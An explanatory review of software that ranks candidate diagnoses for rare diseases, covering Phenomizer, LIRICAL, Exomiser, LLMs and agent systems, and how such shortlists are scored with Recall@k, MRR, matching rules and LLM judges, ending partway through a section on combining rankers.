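# Ranked shortlists for rare-disease diagnosis: how reliable they are and how they are tested

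## Ranked shortlists for rare diseases and the tools that make them

Software for diagnosing rare diseases takes a description of a patient and returns a ranked list of diseases that might explain it. The first few entries are the shortlist. A clinician decides which of these deserve attention and orders tests that could confirm or exclude them. Programs that draw on curated medical databases have produced such lists since at least 2009, and large language models (LLMs) can now write one from a short description of the patient. Much of a list's usefulness comes from its order, because the databases hold thousands of diseases and no clinician investigates them all.

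### Rare diseases and the wait for a diagnosis

A disease is usually defined as rare if it affects no more than 1 person in 2,000. European Union law on orphan medicines uses this threshold, according to *Assessing rare diseases prevalence using literature quantification*. So does WHO's *Rare Diseases* (2025), a draft World Health Assembly resolution that counts over 7,000 such diseases and more than 300 million people living with them. Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases*, found 6,172 rare diseases, about 72% of them genetic, in Orphanet, the database of an international consortium coordinated from France. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, put the number above 10,000. Some of the gap probably comes from how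 finely each catalogue divides diseases. Bardet–Biedl syndrome, for example, can be counted as one disease or as a separate disease for each gene that causes it.

Most rare diseases are extremely rare, but most patients have one of the more common ones. In the Orphanet data, 84.5% of the diseases analysed affected fewer than 1 person in a million, while 149 diseases accounted for between 77% and 81% of patients. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* attributes less than 1% of that country's rare-disease patients to the 3,135 diseases at or below 1 per million. A program could therefore do well for most patients even if it did badly on most diseases. Researchers call the rarest group "ultra-rare", but they define it differently. Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, include everything below 10 per million, while a stricter definition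 stops at 1 per million.

Rare diseases often take years to diagnose. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region* covers 7,909 patients in southern Italy, who waited an average of 3.4 years between first symptoms and diagnosis; 46% waited more than a year. A study of 324 patients in Galicia, summarised in the review *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases*, found an average wait of 4.8 years. In a European survey of 12,000 people, cited in *The Experiences of Patients With Rare Diseases in Pennsylvania*, a quarter had waited between 5 and 30 years. These figures leave out people who are still waiting for a diagnosis.

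The Galician researchers named physicians' lack of knowledge or experience of rare diseases as the main cause of delay, ahead of the shortage of specialised centres and limited access to genetic testing. A ranked list can help by showing doctors diseases they have never encountered, even if it doesn't settle the diagnosis. Rare diseases share many signs, and some differ only in the gene at fault, so a patient's findings alone often leave several candidates until a further test separates them. According to *Objectivizing issues in the diagnosis of complex rare diseases*, most systems code the patient's findings in a standard vocabulary, measure how similar the patient is to each disease, and return a ranked list. Robinson, Ravanmehr and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Clinical Genomics with a Likelihood Ratio Paradigm*, pointed out that an ordered list gives the reader no way to decide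 how many entries to examine closely.

### Findings, disease profiles and patient records

Doctors describe the same sign in different words, so a program that compared their notes word for word would miss many matches. The Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) solves this by giving each abnormality a code, a definition and a set of synonyms. *Bioontologies*, a lecture by Robinson, one of the HPO's creators, gives the example of macrocephaly (HP:0000256), which is defined as a head circumference above the 97th centile for age and sex and has "large head" and "big head" among its synonyms. The September 2019 release had 13,182 terms for abnormalities, arranged in a hierarchy. Polar cataract is listed under cataract, which is listed under abnormality of the lens, so the programs automatically treat a patient with a polar cataract as also having a cataract.

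Curators use the same terms to build disease profiles. They read published papers and record which findings patients with a disease had, how often, sometimes at what age, and which paper supports each entry. Some frequencies are more reliable than others because they are based on more patients. Seizures were found in 19 of 437 people with neurofibromatosis type 1, or about 4%, whereas the frequency of one heart defect in Meckel syndrome type 7 comes from two patients out of seven. Jiang, Fu and colleagues counted 8,553 diseases with profiles listed under numbers from OMIM (Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man), a catalogue of genetic diseases. Orphanet has its own codes, and another vocabulary, Mondo, maps between the two systems.

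Patients' records also have a standard format, called the phenopacket. Each phenopacket describes one person and lists the findings that doctors observed, those they looked for and excluded, the person's age and sex where available, and the diagnosis. Phenopacket Store is a public collection of these files, which curators extract mainly from published case reports. *Learning to Fuse LLMs with Ontology Rankers for Rare-Disease Diagnosis* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used a version with 10,377 cases from 1,733 publications.

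An invented patient, an eight-year-old boy, will show how the tools differ. He has global developmental delay, rod-cone dystrophy (progressive degeneration of the retina) and polar cataract (clouding at one pole of the lens). Suppose developmental delay appears in the profiles of 1 disease in 5, rod-cone dystrophy in 1 in 50, and polar cataract in 1 in 1,000.

### Ranking by similarity

Phenomizer, published in 2009, weighs each finding by how far it narrows the field. The measure is called information content:

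IC(t) = −log p(t)

Here p(t) is the share of diseases whose profiles include the term t or one of its subtypes. With logarithms to base 2, the boy's developmental delay has an information content of 2.32, his rod-cone dystrophy 5.64 and his polar cataract 9.97. The term at the root of the hierarchy applies to every disease, so its information content is 0.

Two terms can match without being identical. Schulz, Köhler and colleagues, who include Phenomizer's developers, define the similarity of two terms in *Exact score distribution computation for ontological similarity searches* as the information content of the most informative ancestor the terms share. If a disease's profile has zonular cataract and the boy has polar cataract, that ancestor is cataract. If 1 disease in 20 features some kind of cataract, the match scores 4.32.

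Phenomizer finds the best match in the disease's profile for each of the patient's findings, then averages the match scores. A disease with all three of the boy's findings scores (2.32 + 5.64 + 9.97)/3, or about 6.0. The disease with the other type of cataract scores 4.1. One unusual finding can outweigh two more common ones. A disease that matches only the polar cataract scores 3.3, while one that matches only the delay and the retinal degeneration scores 2.7, ignoring the small credit for distantly related terms.

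These raw scores favour diseases with long profiles, which offer more chances of a good match. Phenomizer corrects for this with a p-value, the share of all possible sets of three HPO terms that would score at least as high against the same disease. Random sets also tend to score high against a disease with a long profile, so such a disease needs a higher score to reach the same p-value. Counting every set is slow because 10,000 terms form about 167 billion sets of three, so Phenomizer's developers at first estimated the p-value from random samples. Schulz and colleagues later computed it exactly by grouping terms that contribute equally to the score.

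A p-value of 0.001 for a disease would mean that one in a thousand random sets of findings fits it as well as the boy's do, not that he has a 99.9% chance of having it. Diseases also tie often enough that staff need a procedure for handling ties. *A 26-hour system of highly sensitive whole genome sequencing for emergency management* describes a hospital programme where, if many diseases scored equally, staff ran Phenomizer again with different but overlapping sets of findings, for example after making a key feature mandatory or dropping one that seemed to belong to a second disorder.

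### Ranking by probability

LIRICAL, the program that Robinson and colleagues introduced in 2020, estimates how probable each disease is. It treats every finding as a diagnostic test with a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(finding, given the disease) / P(finding, given some other disease)

The numerator of LIRICAL's likelihood ratio is the frequency of the finding given in the disease's profile. If the profile gives no frequency, LIRICAL assumes 100%. The denominator is the average frequency of the finding across all the other diseases. This assumes that anyone sent for genomic testing has some genetic disease, so the developers did not have to estimate how common thousands of findings are in the general population.

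LIRICAL starts every disease at the same probability, which was 1 in 7,596 in the 2020 version. Take 1 in 10,000 for easy arithmetic, and a candidate, disease A, in which 4% of patients develop polar cataract. Across other diseases the figure is 0.1%, so the likelihood ratio is 40. If p is the starting probability, the new one is

p × LR / (1 − p + p × LR)

and the boy's polar cataract lifts disease A from 0.01% to about 0.4%. Every patient with disease A has rod-cone dystrophy, against 2% of patients with other diseases. That ratio is 50, and the probability rises to about 17%. Developmental delay is universal in disease A too, but 20% of other patients have it; its ratio of 5 brings the total to 50%. Polar cataract, by far the weightiest finding for Phenomizer, now counts for slightly less than the retinal degeneration, because few people with disease A ever develop it. The invented ratios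 are realistic ones. In a sample output in the documentation of LIRICAL, rod-cone dystrophy has a ratio of 45 and global developmental delay 6.8.

When nothing in a disease's profile resembles one of the patient's findings, LIRICAL applies a ratio of 1/100. If disease A's profile had contained nothing like developmental delay, its probability for the boy would have dropped from 17% to 0.2%, even if the delay had a separate cause. The ratio is 1/1,000 if curators have recorded that the disease does not cause the finding. For example, a dislocated lens, which is typical of Marfan syndrome, counts against the otherwise similar Loeys–Dietz syndrome in this way. Near matches score between a full match and a mismatch. If the patient's term is a subtype of the one in the profile, LIRICAL divides the recorded frequency by the number of subtypes.

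Two of LIRICAL's assumptions can make its percentages inaccurate. It multiplies the ratios as if the findings were independent, so when one process damages both the retina and the lens, it partly counts the same evidence twice and the result is too high. It also gives every disease the same starting probability, regardless of how common the disease is. Robinson and colleagues defend this for large sequencing projects because they guess that doctors recognise the more common genetic diseases without such help. For general care, they suggest using Orphanet's prevalence figures.

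The percentages in one LIRICAL list need not add up to 100, because the tool compares each disease separately with everything else. In one simulated case from the 2020 paper, Marfan syndrome came first at 100% and a related syndrome second at 99%.

### Lists written by language models

An LLM can list diagnoses from a description of the boy without disease profiles, using whatever it learned about diseases from its training text. Reese and colleagues automated this with software that turned each phenopacket into a short clinical description. The description gave the patient's sex, the age at onset and at the last examination, and the findings observed and excluded. Each model then returned a list of disease names.

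Those names must be converted to codes before a computer can score them. Reese and colleagues first looked for an exact match among Mondo's disease names and synonyms, then took the closest match above a threshold. This gave 94% of the entries a code. The models tended to write broad clinical names, such as geleophysic dysplasia, where a genetic tool would return a numbered subtype. For the boy, a model might well list Bardet–Biedl syndrome first without specifying which of the syndrome's many genes to suspect.

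An LLM can name a disease that no curator has profiled, but its ranking comes with no calculation that a clinician could inspect. When Jiang, Peng and colleagues combined LLM lists with Phenomizer's, they had to discard Phenomizer's scores and keep only the rank positions, because the LLMs supplied no comparable scores. A prompt can ask for a confidence figure beside each disease, but the model generates that figure in the same way it generates the names.

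In agent systems, an LLM runs searches and other software. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one called DeepRare, which has more than 40 tools. Given the boy's findings, it would retrieve research articles, guidelines and records of similar patients, and draft some candidate diagnoses. It would then search for evidence for or against each candidate. If it ruled them all out, it would collect more material and repeat the cycle. Searching also keeps the system up to date, which matters because researchers describe some 260 to 280 new genetic diseases a year, according to an estimate that Zhao and colleagues cite. The final list comes with a written argument for each disease and links to the sources. A doctor can use the links to check the argument, but the LLM still determines each disease's position on the list.

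### What genetic data add

The boy's doctors would probably also order exome sequencing, which reads the protein-coding parts of the genome. Sequencing alone seldom identifies the cause, because a typical result contains tens or hundreds of variants that standard software predicts to be harmful. Combining the variants with the boy's findings leaves fewer candidates, since the findings show which genes are worth suspecting and the variants show which of those genes are altered.

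LIRICAL treats the genotype as one more test. A variant listed as pathogenic in ClinVar, a public archive of genetic variants, gets a ratio of 1,000. If the boy had such a variant in the gene for disease A, his probability of having the disease would rise from 50% to 99.9%. In the version of the case with the unexplained developmental delay, it would rise from 0.2% to about 67%. *An Agentic System* reports that at one Shanghai hospital, DeepRare ranked the right disease first in 39.9% of cases without exome data and 69.1% with it.

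Exomiser, which England's genomic service uses, works from the patient's variants. According to Genomics England, the program discards poor-quality variants and most of those outside the coding regions, and keeps the ones found in fewer than 0.1% of reference genomes (2% where a disease requires two different variants in the same gene). It gives each remaining variant a score from 0 to 1 for rarity and predicted harm. Separately, it gives each gene a phenotype score based on the patient's closest match among the human diseases linked to the gene, mice and zebrafish with the equivalent gene altered, and the conditions linked to genes whose proteins interact with that gene's protein. A regression model trained on solved cases from the 100,000 Genomes Project combines the two scores.

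A worked example in *Interpreting the Results*, part of Exomiser's documentation, shows why both scores matter. The patient has short fingers, broad thumbs and big toes, and skull bones that fused too early. The top two genes, FGFR2 and ENPP1, have almost identical variant scores (1.0 and 0.9996). Their phenotype scores are 1.0 and 0.58, so FGFR2 ranks clearly ahead, with an overall score of 0.998 against 0.869. MUC6 ranks seventh, although it has no matching human disease and its phenotype score comes entirely from a neighbouring gene.

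Exomiser is built to rank genes, whereas Phenomizer and LIRICAL rank diseases. Variants in the gene FBN1 cause eight diseases, including Marfan syndrome, so a list with FBN1 on top does not show which of the eight the patient has. However, Exomiser can point to a gene that nobody has yet tied to a disease. LIRICAL can propose a disease whose gene is still unknown. In 2020, that was true of 2,431 of the 7,623 diseases in its database. Reese and colleagues ran Exomiser without genetic data and obtained a list of diseases, but Jiang, Peng and colleagues left Exomiser out of their main comparison, partly because it natively ranks genes even without genetic data.

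### What a position in the list means

| Tool | What it ranks | What stands beside each entry | What first place means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenomizer | Diseases | A p-value | The match that random findings would be least likely to equal |
| LIRICAL | Diseases | An estimated probability | The most probable disease, if all were equally likely at the start |
| Exomiser | Genes and their variants | A combined score from 0 to 1 | The best joint fit of variant and findings |
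| LLM | Disease names | Nothing, or a stated confidence | The name that the model wrote first |
| Agent system | Disease names | An argument with sources | The model's preferred candidate after its searches |

Even when entries have scores, comparing them between patients can mislead. Several very specific findings in one patient can raise the similarity scores of many diseases at once, so a top score of 6.0 may be strong for one patient and ordinary for another.

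Every list also has a first entry, even when the right disease is missing. Robinson and colleagues put the success rate of genomic diagnosis at about 40% across a wide range of conditions, and concluded that the top-ranked gene will often be a poor candidate. LIRICAL's probabilities give some warning of this, which a list of disease names alone does not. When LIRICAL's developers replaced patients' findings with random ones, the first entry's average probability fell close to zero.

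## How a shortlist is scored

To find out how often a tool's first entries are right, researchers run it on patients whose disease doctors have already confirmed. They withhold that disease, the reference diagnosis, from the tool and then look for it in the list. They also have to decide how to treat ties, failed runs and near misses, and these decisions can raise or lower the same tool's score.

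### Recall@k and mean reciprocal rank

Suppose a tool ranks diseases for ten patients. Eight of the reference diagnoses appear at positions 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 15, and the other two do not appear. Recall@k, also called top-k accuracy, is the share of cases in which the reference diagnosis is among the first k entries. Three of the ten are in first place, so Recall@1 is 30%. Recall@3 is 50%, Recall@5 is 60% and Recall@10 is 70%.

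Recall@5 gives a disease in fifth place the same credit as one in first place, and a disease in sixth place gets nothing. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) gives some credit for every position: 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, with 0 for an absent disease. For the ten patients,

MRR = (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/8 + 1/15 + 0 + 0) / 10 ≈ 0.42

Most of the score comes from the three diagnoses ranked first. Moving one diagnosis from second place to first would add 0.05 to the score, while moving another from fifteenth to eighth would add less than 0.01.

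The reciprocal of an MRR can be a misleading guide to where the right disease appears on a shortlist. *Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2024) reported an MRR of 0.24 and noted that its reciprocal corresponds to a rank of 4.2. But GPT-4 seldom put the right disease near fourth place. The disease came first in 19.2% of cases, second or third in 9.4%, and between fourth and tenth in 3.9%. In the remaining two-thirds it was not in the first ten, so a doctor who read only the first four or five entries would usually have missed it.

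Some studies also report normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which reduces the score for lower positions more gently than reciprocal rank does. With one right answer, the score is 1/log₂(1 + position), so a right answer in second place scores 0.63 instead of 0.5. NDCG is more useful when several entries can be right. *RareLens* (2026) applies it to ranked lists of recommended tests.

### Choices that change the score

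The choice of k, the number of top entries scored, can change which tool looks better. Jiang and colleagues, who combined LLM lists with Phenomizer's, tested MedGemma-27B and Qwen2.5-7B. MedGemma included the right disease in its ten entries in 33.4% of cases, against 30.0% for Qwen, but Qwen ranked it first more often, in 13.9% of cases against 10.6%. There is no correct k, but a researcher can choose one to suit the intended use. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, chose five because that leaves room for plausible alternatives and is short enough for a doctor to review.

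Ties matter most at first place. If three diseases share the top score and one of them is right, a researcher can keep the program's own order, average over all possible orders (which counts as a third of a hit at k = 1), or assume the worst and rank the right disease third. Jiang and colleagues applied all three rules to several published formulas for merging two ranked lists. Bayes-fuse had a higher Recall@1 than Borda-fuse in the program's own order (12.0% versus 10.2%), but a lower one with averaging (6.7% versus 10.1%) and in the worst case (3.3% versus 9.7%).

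In Phenomizer's lists, several well-matching diseases often share the same tiny p-value, and the program breaks the tie by putting the one with the higher similarity score first. When Jiang and colleagues sorted its output by p-value alone, Recall@1 fell from 12.2% to 4.3%. Bridges, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a standard benchmark for phenotype-driven variant and gene prioritisation algorithms*, warn that focusing on recall may encourage long runs of tied candidates, which improve the odds of a hit without helping anyone choose between them.

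Sometimes a tool returns nothing that a computer can read. If the two absent diagnoses in the ten-patient example came from unreadable outputs and a researcher dropped those cases, Recall@1 would rise from 30% to 37.5% and MRR from 0.42 to 0.53. The effect can be negligible, as when Reese and colleagues left out three failed requests among 5,267 in their 2024 test of GPT-4. But OpenBioLLM-8B, a small medical model, returned no usable list for 955 of Jiang and colleagues' 2,227 test cases. Its Recall@1 was 2.0% over all the cases and would have been about 3.5% without those 955.

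The difficulty of the task depends on the set of candidate diseases. RAMEDIS, a public collection of 624 patients, covers 74 metabolic diseases. A program that picked five of the 74 at random would include the right one 6.8% of the time. Five random picks from the 8,553 candidates that Jiang and colleagues used would include it 0.06% of the time.

Researchers may also exclude patients whose disease is not among the candidates. Jiang and colleagues lost only 19 of 2,246 test cases for this reason or because the record contained no findings. Other collections would lose far more. *NSIDDx* (Singh, 2026) used 3,562 published reports of unusual cases, and only about 700 had a diagnosis whose name exactly matched an entry in the disease databases. A score based on those 700 would be weak evidence about the rest.

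Finally, a tool's score can be averaged over cases or over diseases. Suppose a test set has eight patients with the same disease and two patients who each have a different disease. If the tool diagnoses the first eight correctly and misses the other two, it scores 80% by case but 33% by disease, because it succeeds on only one of the three diseases. The 5,213 cases that Reese and colleagues used in 2026 cover 378 diseases, an average of about 14 cases per disease, so a few heavily reported diseases could sway an average by case. Chen and colleagues limited this effect in one of their test sets by taking at most three cases of each disease.

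### The PhEval framework

A program's settings can distort a comparison. Bridges and colleagues describe a comparison of ten gene-ranking programs in which Exomiser's results differed markedly from those of earlier tests. Exomiser's developers traced the difference to the other team's settings, which were probably wrong for the purpose. They could do this only because that team had published its data.

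Bridges and colleagues built PhEval to make comparisons of diagnostic programs repeatable. PhEval converts phenopackets into each program's input format, runs the programs with recorded versions and settings, and reduces every output to a list of entries and scores. It then re-ranks each program's entries by score, so that all the rankings follow the same rule. Reese and colleagues used PhEval to compare Exomiser with LLMs.

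The framework can also deliberately make patients' records less accurate to test how well a program works with flawed data. For a patient with 16 findings, a setting of 0.5 keeps 8, replaces 4 with broader terms from the HPO and replaces the other 4 with terms picked at random.

PhEval calculates Recall@k, MRR and NDCG, along with measures that treat first place as a yes-or-no test, some of which can be misleading. It counts a wrong entry in first place as a false positive, the right disease anywhere lower as a false negative, and every other lower entry as a true negative. A list of 1,000 diseases with the right one in second place therefore has one false positive, one false negative and 998 true negatives, which gives an accuracy of 99.8% even though the first entry is wrong.

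The large number of true negatives also affects the area under the ROC curve, a common summary of how well a test separates right from wrong answers. Bridges and colleagues found high values for every program they ran on patients' findings alone. The area under the precision–recall curve leaves out true negatives. On that measure, Exomiser scored 0.02 out of 1 without genetic data and 0.76 with it.

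### What counts as a match

All these measures require a rule for deciding which entries are right. The strictest rule accepts an entry only if its code exactly matches that of the reference diagnosis. In *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases*, Nguyen, Gray and colleagues (2026) scored the same lists for 370 published cases by this rule and by a looser one, in which an LLM judge also accepted synonyms. Their agent system, liteOdyssey, had a Recall@1 of 55.9% by exact OMIM number and 58.6% by the judge. The underlying LLM without tools scored 34.3% and 35.1%. The looser rule raised the agent system's score slightly more, but the agent system outperformed the LLM alone under both rules.

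The matching rule affects the score far more when names are compared instead of codes. Singh ran a small LLM on 500 of the unusual case reports and scored its first five entries under several rules. The reference diagnosis counted as present in 6.6% of cases if the names had to be identical, 34.4% if they had to share enough words, and 75.2% if a program that measures similarity of meaning rated them close enough. Singh attributes the gap mainly to differences in vocabulary, which surely explain part of it. But the names of two different diseases can also be close in meaning, and no clinician checked how many of the extra matches were real, so the 75.2% is better read as an upper limit.

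Scoring by word overlap can also rank models in the wrong order. *Mind the Rarities* (2026) compares two models in a test on rare skin diseases. The model that scored higher on BLEU, a measure of shared wording, was 8% less accurate when an LLM judged whether the diagnoses meant the same disease.

### Subtypes and parent diseases

Scorers face a harder decision when an answer is right but too general. Geleophysic dysplasia, an inherited growth disorder, has three numbered subtypes in Mondo. If the reference diagnosis is geleophysic dysplasia 2 and an LLM writes "geleophysic dysplasia", the answer is wrong under the exact rule. Reese and colleagues marked it right, because they had given the tools no genetic data and the subtypes are clinically alike. They grouped Exomiser's numbered subtypes in the same way, so that its more precise answers neither helped nor hurt its score.

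Giving credit for a broader diagnosis, such as "geleophysic dysplasia" when the correct answer is geleophysic dysplasia 2, seems fair for a test based on findings alone, because a doctor who reads it knows which genes to examine. But the rule needs a limit, since "genetic disease" is also a parent of geleophysic dysplasia 2. Reese and colleagues required the reference diagnosis to be a close descendant of the tool's answer.

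The original scale for RareArena, a collection of published cases, gives 2 points for the exact disease or a synonym, 1 for a parent disease and 0 for anything else. Chen and colleagues allowed the single point only if the parent had fewer than ten diseases beneath it in Orphanet's classification. For a patient with long-chain 3-hydroxyacyl-CoA dehydrogenase deficiency, a disorder of fat metabolism, they would accept the same name without "long-chain" but not "metabolic disease with cataract". An answer more specific than the reference diagnosis scored 0, which is strict because a tool might name the correct subtype of a disease that the original doctors had recorded only in general terms.

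### Judgement by doctors

People, usually doctors, judged the matches in 34 of the 36 earlier LLM studies that Reese and colleagues reviewed. Doctors can recognise a synonym that a computer misses, but they often disagree about nearly correct diagnoses. Reese and colleagues cite a study of 80 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in which two scorers gave the same score only 66% of the time.

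For example, in one case from that journal, the final diagnosis was a heart attack associated with pregnancy, probably caused by a tear in a coronary artery. GPT-4 suggested peripartum cardiomyopathy, a weakening of the heart muscle around childbirth. That is the wrong disease, but a scorer could reasonably call it helpful because it would send the patient to a cardiologist.

A graded scale records near misses, but it also gives scorers more chances to differ. Nguyen and colleagues asked two doctors to grade 240 lists from 0 (no close suggestion) to 5 (the exact diagnosis) without knowing which system had produced them. The doctors disagreed on 66 lists, and a third doctor settled those. Their agreement was 0.91 on a statistic that penalises large gaps more heavily, where 1 is perfect, so most of the disagreements must have been small.

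Measured accuracy depends on how close a diagnosis must be to count as correct. liteOdyssey was tested on 515 patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a US programme for people whose ordinary medical work-up has failed. By automated scoring, it ranked the right disease first for 20.4% of them. By the doctors' grades, weighted to represent all 515 patients, the figure was 31.8% when only exact diagnoses counted and 41.1% when very close ones counted too.

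### Automatic mapping and the audit of failed names

Mapping every answer to a disease code means all the lists can be scored by the same rule, without anyone having to judge each case. Reese and colleagues used Mondo codes. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (2025) describes a similar procedure with Orphanet codes, which the researchers preferred because Orphanet also arranges rare diseases in a hierarchy suited to analysis by body system.

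The mapping program could make LLMs look worse than they are by failing to recognise good answers. To check this, Jiang and colleagues audited 400 mapping failures, 100 from each of four models. In some, the software had found no disease name in the output, and in the rest it had found a name but could not match it to an OMIM number. Two clinical experts independently classified each failure without seeing the model's identity, the case or the reference diagnosis.

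The experts reviewed 190 names drawn at random from all unmatched answers and blamed the mapping program for only 22% to 23% of them. They classed about half (49% to 53%) as invalid or invented names. The rest included real diseases without an OMIM number and names at the wrong level of detail. The experts chose the same category for 86% of the names.

Jiang and colleagues then added the experts' corrections to the mapping and scored the lists again. The corrections fixed 41 to 53 names, depending on the expert, and changed the first entry in 5 to 9 lists. None of those changes made a wrong first entry right or a right one wrong, so Recall@1 did not change. This is good evidence that mapping errors did not explain the models' low Recall@1 scores. It is weaker evidence about Recall@10, which depends on names further down the list. The sample was also small compared with the thousands of names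 the models produced.

### LLMs as judges

Researchers increasingly use a second LLM to judge whether an answer matches the reference diagnosis. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) counts 19 studies that used such judges for diagnosis or screening. The judge receives the reference diagnosis and the list, and returns either a yes-or-no answer or a grade. *Rare Disease Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models at Scale* (2025) uses both, with one prompt for finding the first match in the list and another for rating how similar the list is to the reference diagnosis.

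Judges do well at the narrow task of recognising a disease under another name. Chen and colleagues report how closely GPT-4o's scores on RareArena's 0-to-2 scale matched those of two clinicians. Agreement, measured by kappa, which allows for chance, was 0.95 and 0.97 for the first entry. It fell to 0.83 and 0.87 for the first five, close to the 0.89 between the two clinicians. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), a clinician checked GPT-5.1 on several tasks, including finding a diagnosis's position in a list. On every task, at least 95% of the matches GPT-5.1 reported were real, and it found at least 96% of the real matches.

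*EarlyDx* (2026) tests an LLM judge on diagnoses from emergency departments, where one patient can have several. A second LLM counted the same number of matches as the judge in 89.7% of 6,975 comparisons, and a manual review agreed with the judge's count in 94 of 100. This agreement is reassuring when one tool scores 60% and another 30%, but less so when two tools are three points apart, especially if the judge's errors favour one style of answer.

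A judge may also rate text from its own family of models more highly, so Nguyen and colleagues always used a judge from a different family than the system being tested. Its verdicts matched the doctors' in 86% to 87% of the cases where it was highly confident, and in a smaller share of the others.

Broader judgements are harder to automate. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study that compared five LLM judges with clinicians on eleven criteria. Even the best judge matched the clinicians' ratings on only some of the criteria, and combining several judges helped little. The paper therefore recommends checking a judge separately on each criterion. A judge that reliably recognises synonyms may still be poor at judging whether a list would help a doctor.

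### What the measures leave out

Recall can only rise as k grows, but each extra entry costs time. Suppose a doctor works down each list for the ten patients, checks every entry, and stops on reaching the right disease or the kth entry:

| Entries allowed per patient | Patients diagnosed | Entries checked in total | Wrong entries checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 5 | 23 | 18 |
| 5 | 6 | 33 | 27 |
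| 10 | 7 | 51 | 44 |

Going from five entries to ten finds one more diagnosis and adds 17 wrong entries. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each check involves, which may be a glance at the patient's notes or an invasive biopsy. Bridges and colleagues point out that laboratories with few resources can properly interpret only a handful of variants per patient. They recommend reporting precision, the share of returned entries that are right, alongside recall. However, when each patient has one right answer and every list has k entries, precision at k is Recall@k divided by k, so reporting it makes the burden of checking easier to see but adds no new information about the tool.

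Both measures also treat all mistakes alike. Two tools that each miss one patient in ten have the same recall, even if one misses an untreatable disorder and the other misses Wilson disease, a build-up of copper that drugs can control. A harmless wrong entry also lowers a tool's score as much as one that could lead to dangerous treatment. *DDX-TRACE* (2026) uses an LLM judge to grade the whole list from 0 to 3, with credit for sensible alternatives as well as the right answer. But a list can still get a good grade if it omits the alternative that a doctor most urgently needs to rule out.

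The largest omission from these scores is patients for whom no entry on the shortlist is right. PhEval is designed for cases with one causative gene, variant or disease, and all 515 patients in Nguyen and colleagues' hospital test had eventually received a diagnosis. In practice, many patients do not. Robinson and colleagues give a rough rate of 40 diagnoses per 100 patients for genomic testing. At that rate, a Recall@1 of 30% among the diagnosed patients means that the first entry was known to be right for only 12 of the 100. The 60 undiagnosed patients do not affect the score, whether the tool gave them a confident list of wrong diseases or a warning that nothing fitted.

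## Results on published cases

Researchers often test diagnostic tools on published case reports, which they can collect by the thousand without access to hospital records. In the main tests, Recall@1 ranges from 0.1% to 88%, depending on the tool, the patients and how much information the tool receives about each patient.

### Exomiser and LLMs on the same patients

Reese and colleagues ran Exomiser and seven LLMs on the same 5,213 Phenopacket Store cases, which covered 378 diseases and came from 726 publications. None of the tools received genetic data.

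| Tool | Recall@1 | Recall@3 | Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exomiser | 35.5% | 46.3% | 58.5% |
| o1-preview (OpenAI), the best LLM | 23.6% | 31.2% | 36.8% |
| Meditron3-70B, the best medical LLM | 19% | 28% | 31% |
| Medfound-176B, the weakest LLM | 0.1% | 0.23% | 0.25% |

Exomiser also led among patients with heart, nervous-system or immune findings, and among patients with few or many findings. Medfound's score is weak evidence about medical LLMs in general, because the version its developers had trained for diagnosis was not available.

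Exomiser leads o1-preview by 12 points at first place and by 22 points within the first ten. The second gap may partly reflect the length of the lists, which doesn't affect recall@1. In a related test by many of the same researchers, LLMs listed an average of about 5.5 diseases per patient. An LLM with a list that short has only five or six chances to be right, while Exomiser has ten.

The comparison by Reese and colleagues was not independent. Their preprint lists the Monarch Initiative, which developed Exomiser, among the authors' affiliations. They published their prompts and all the tools' answers, so others can check the scoring. However, they did not fine-tune the LLMs or systematically optimise the prompts, and either step might have raised the LLMs' scores.

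Chen and colleagues got a different ranking on the same collection. RaDaR, an LLM they had trained for rare diseases, had a Recall@5 of 48.2%, higher than that of any other tool they ran, including Exomiser without genetic data. In the test by Exomiser's developers, Exomiser had a Recall@3 of 46.3% and a Recall@10 of 58.5%, so its Recall@5 was between those figures. RaDaR may therefore be no better than Exomiser when Exomiser's developers run it. Each team found its own tool best, and differences in settings or matching rules could explain the disagreement.

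Both teams also tested Exomiser without genetic data, which it was mainly built to use. Reese and colleagues cite a study of 4,877 patients from the 100,000 Genomes Project, all with a known genetic diagnosis, in which Exomiser used both genetic data and findings and ranked the right gene first in 82.6% of cases. That figure may be somewhat high, because Exomiser's scoring model was trained partly on solved cases from the same project.

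### Newer models and combined lists

The LLM scores from Reese and colleagues are now mainly of historical interest. They tested versions of o1-preview and GPT-4o from August and September 2024, and one of their medical models dates from 2023. In a September 2026 paper, Jiang and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which is among the newest models with a published score on Phenopacket Store but not among the strongest now available. It ranked the right disease first in 16.6% of 2,227 cases.

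That is lower than o1-preview's 23.6%, but the two scores cannot be used to measure how much LLMs have improved since 2024, because the tests differed. Jiang and colleagues used a later version of the collection, with about twice as many diseases, and required an answer to match the correct OMIM number. Reese and colleagues also accepted the broader clinical name.

Jiang and colleagues were more interested in whether an LLM could improve a phenotype ranker. Their method takes the first 100 diseases from Phenomizer and up to ten from an LLM, then gives each disease a combined score:

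score = w / (position in Phenomizer's list) + (1 − w) / (position in the LLM's list)

A disease missing from one list scores zero for that list. A small neural network sets the weight w separately for each patient, based on how many findings the patient has, how specific they are, how clearly the leading diseases stand out, and whether the two lists agree. If w is 0.4, a disease that Phenomizer ranks third and the LLM ranks first scores 0.4/3 + 0.6, or 0.73. A disease that Phenomizer ranks first and the LLM omits scores 0.4.

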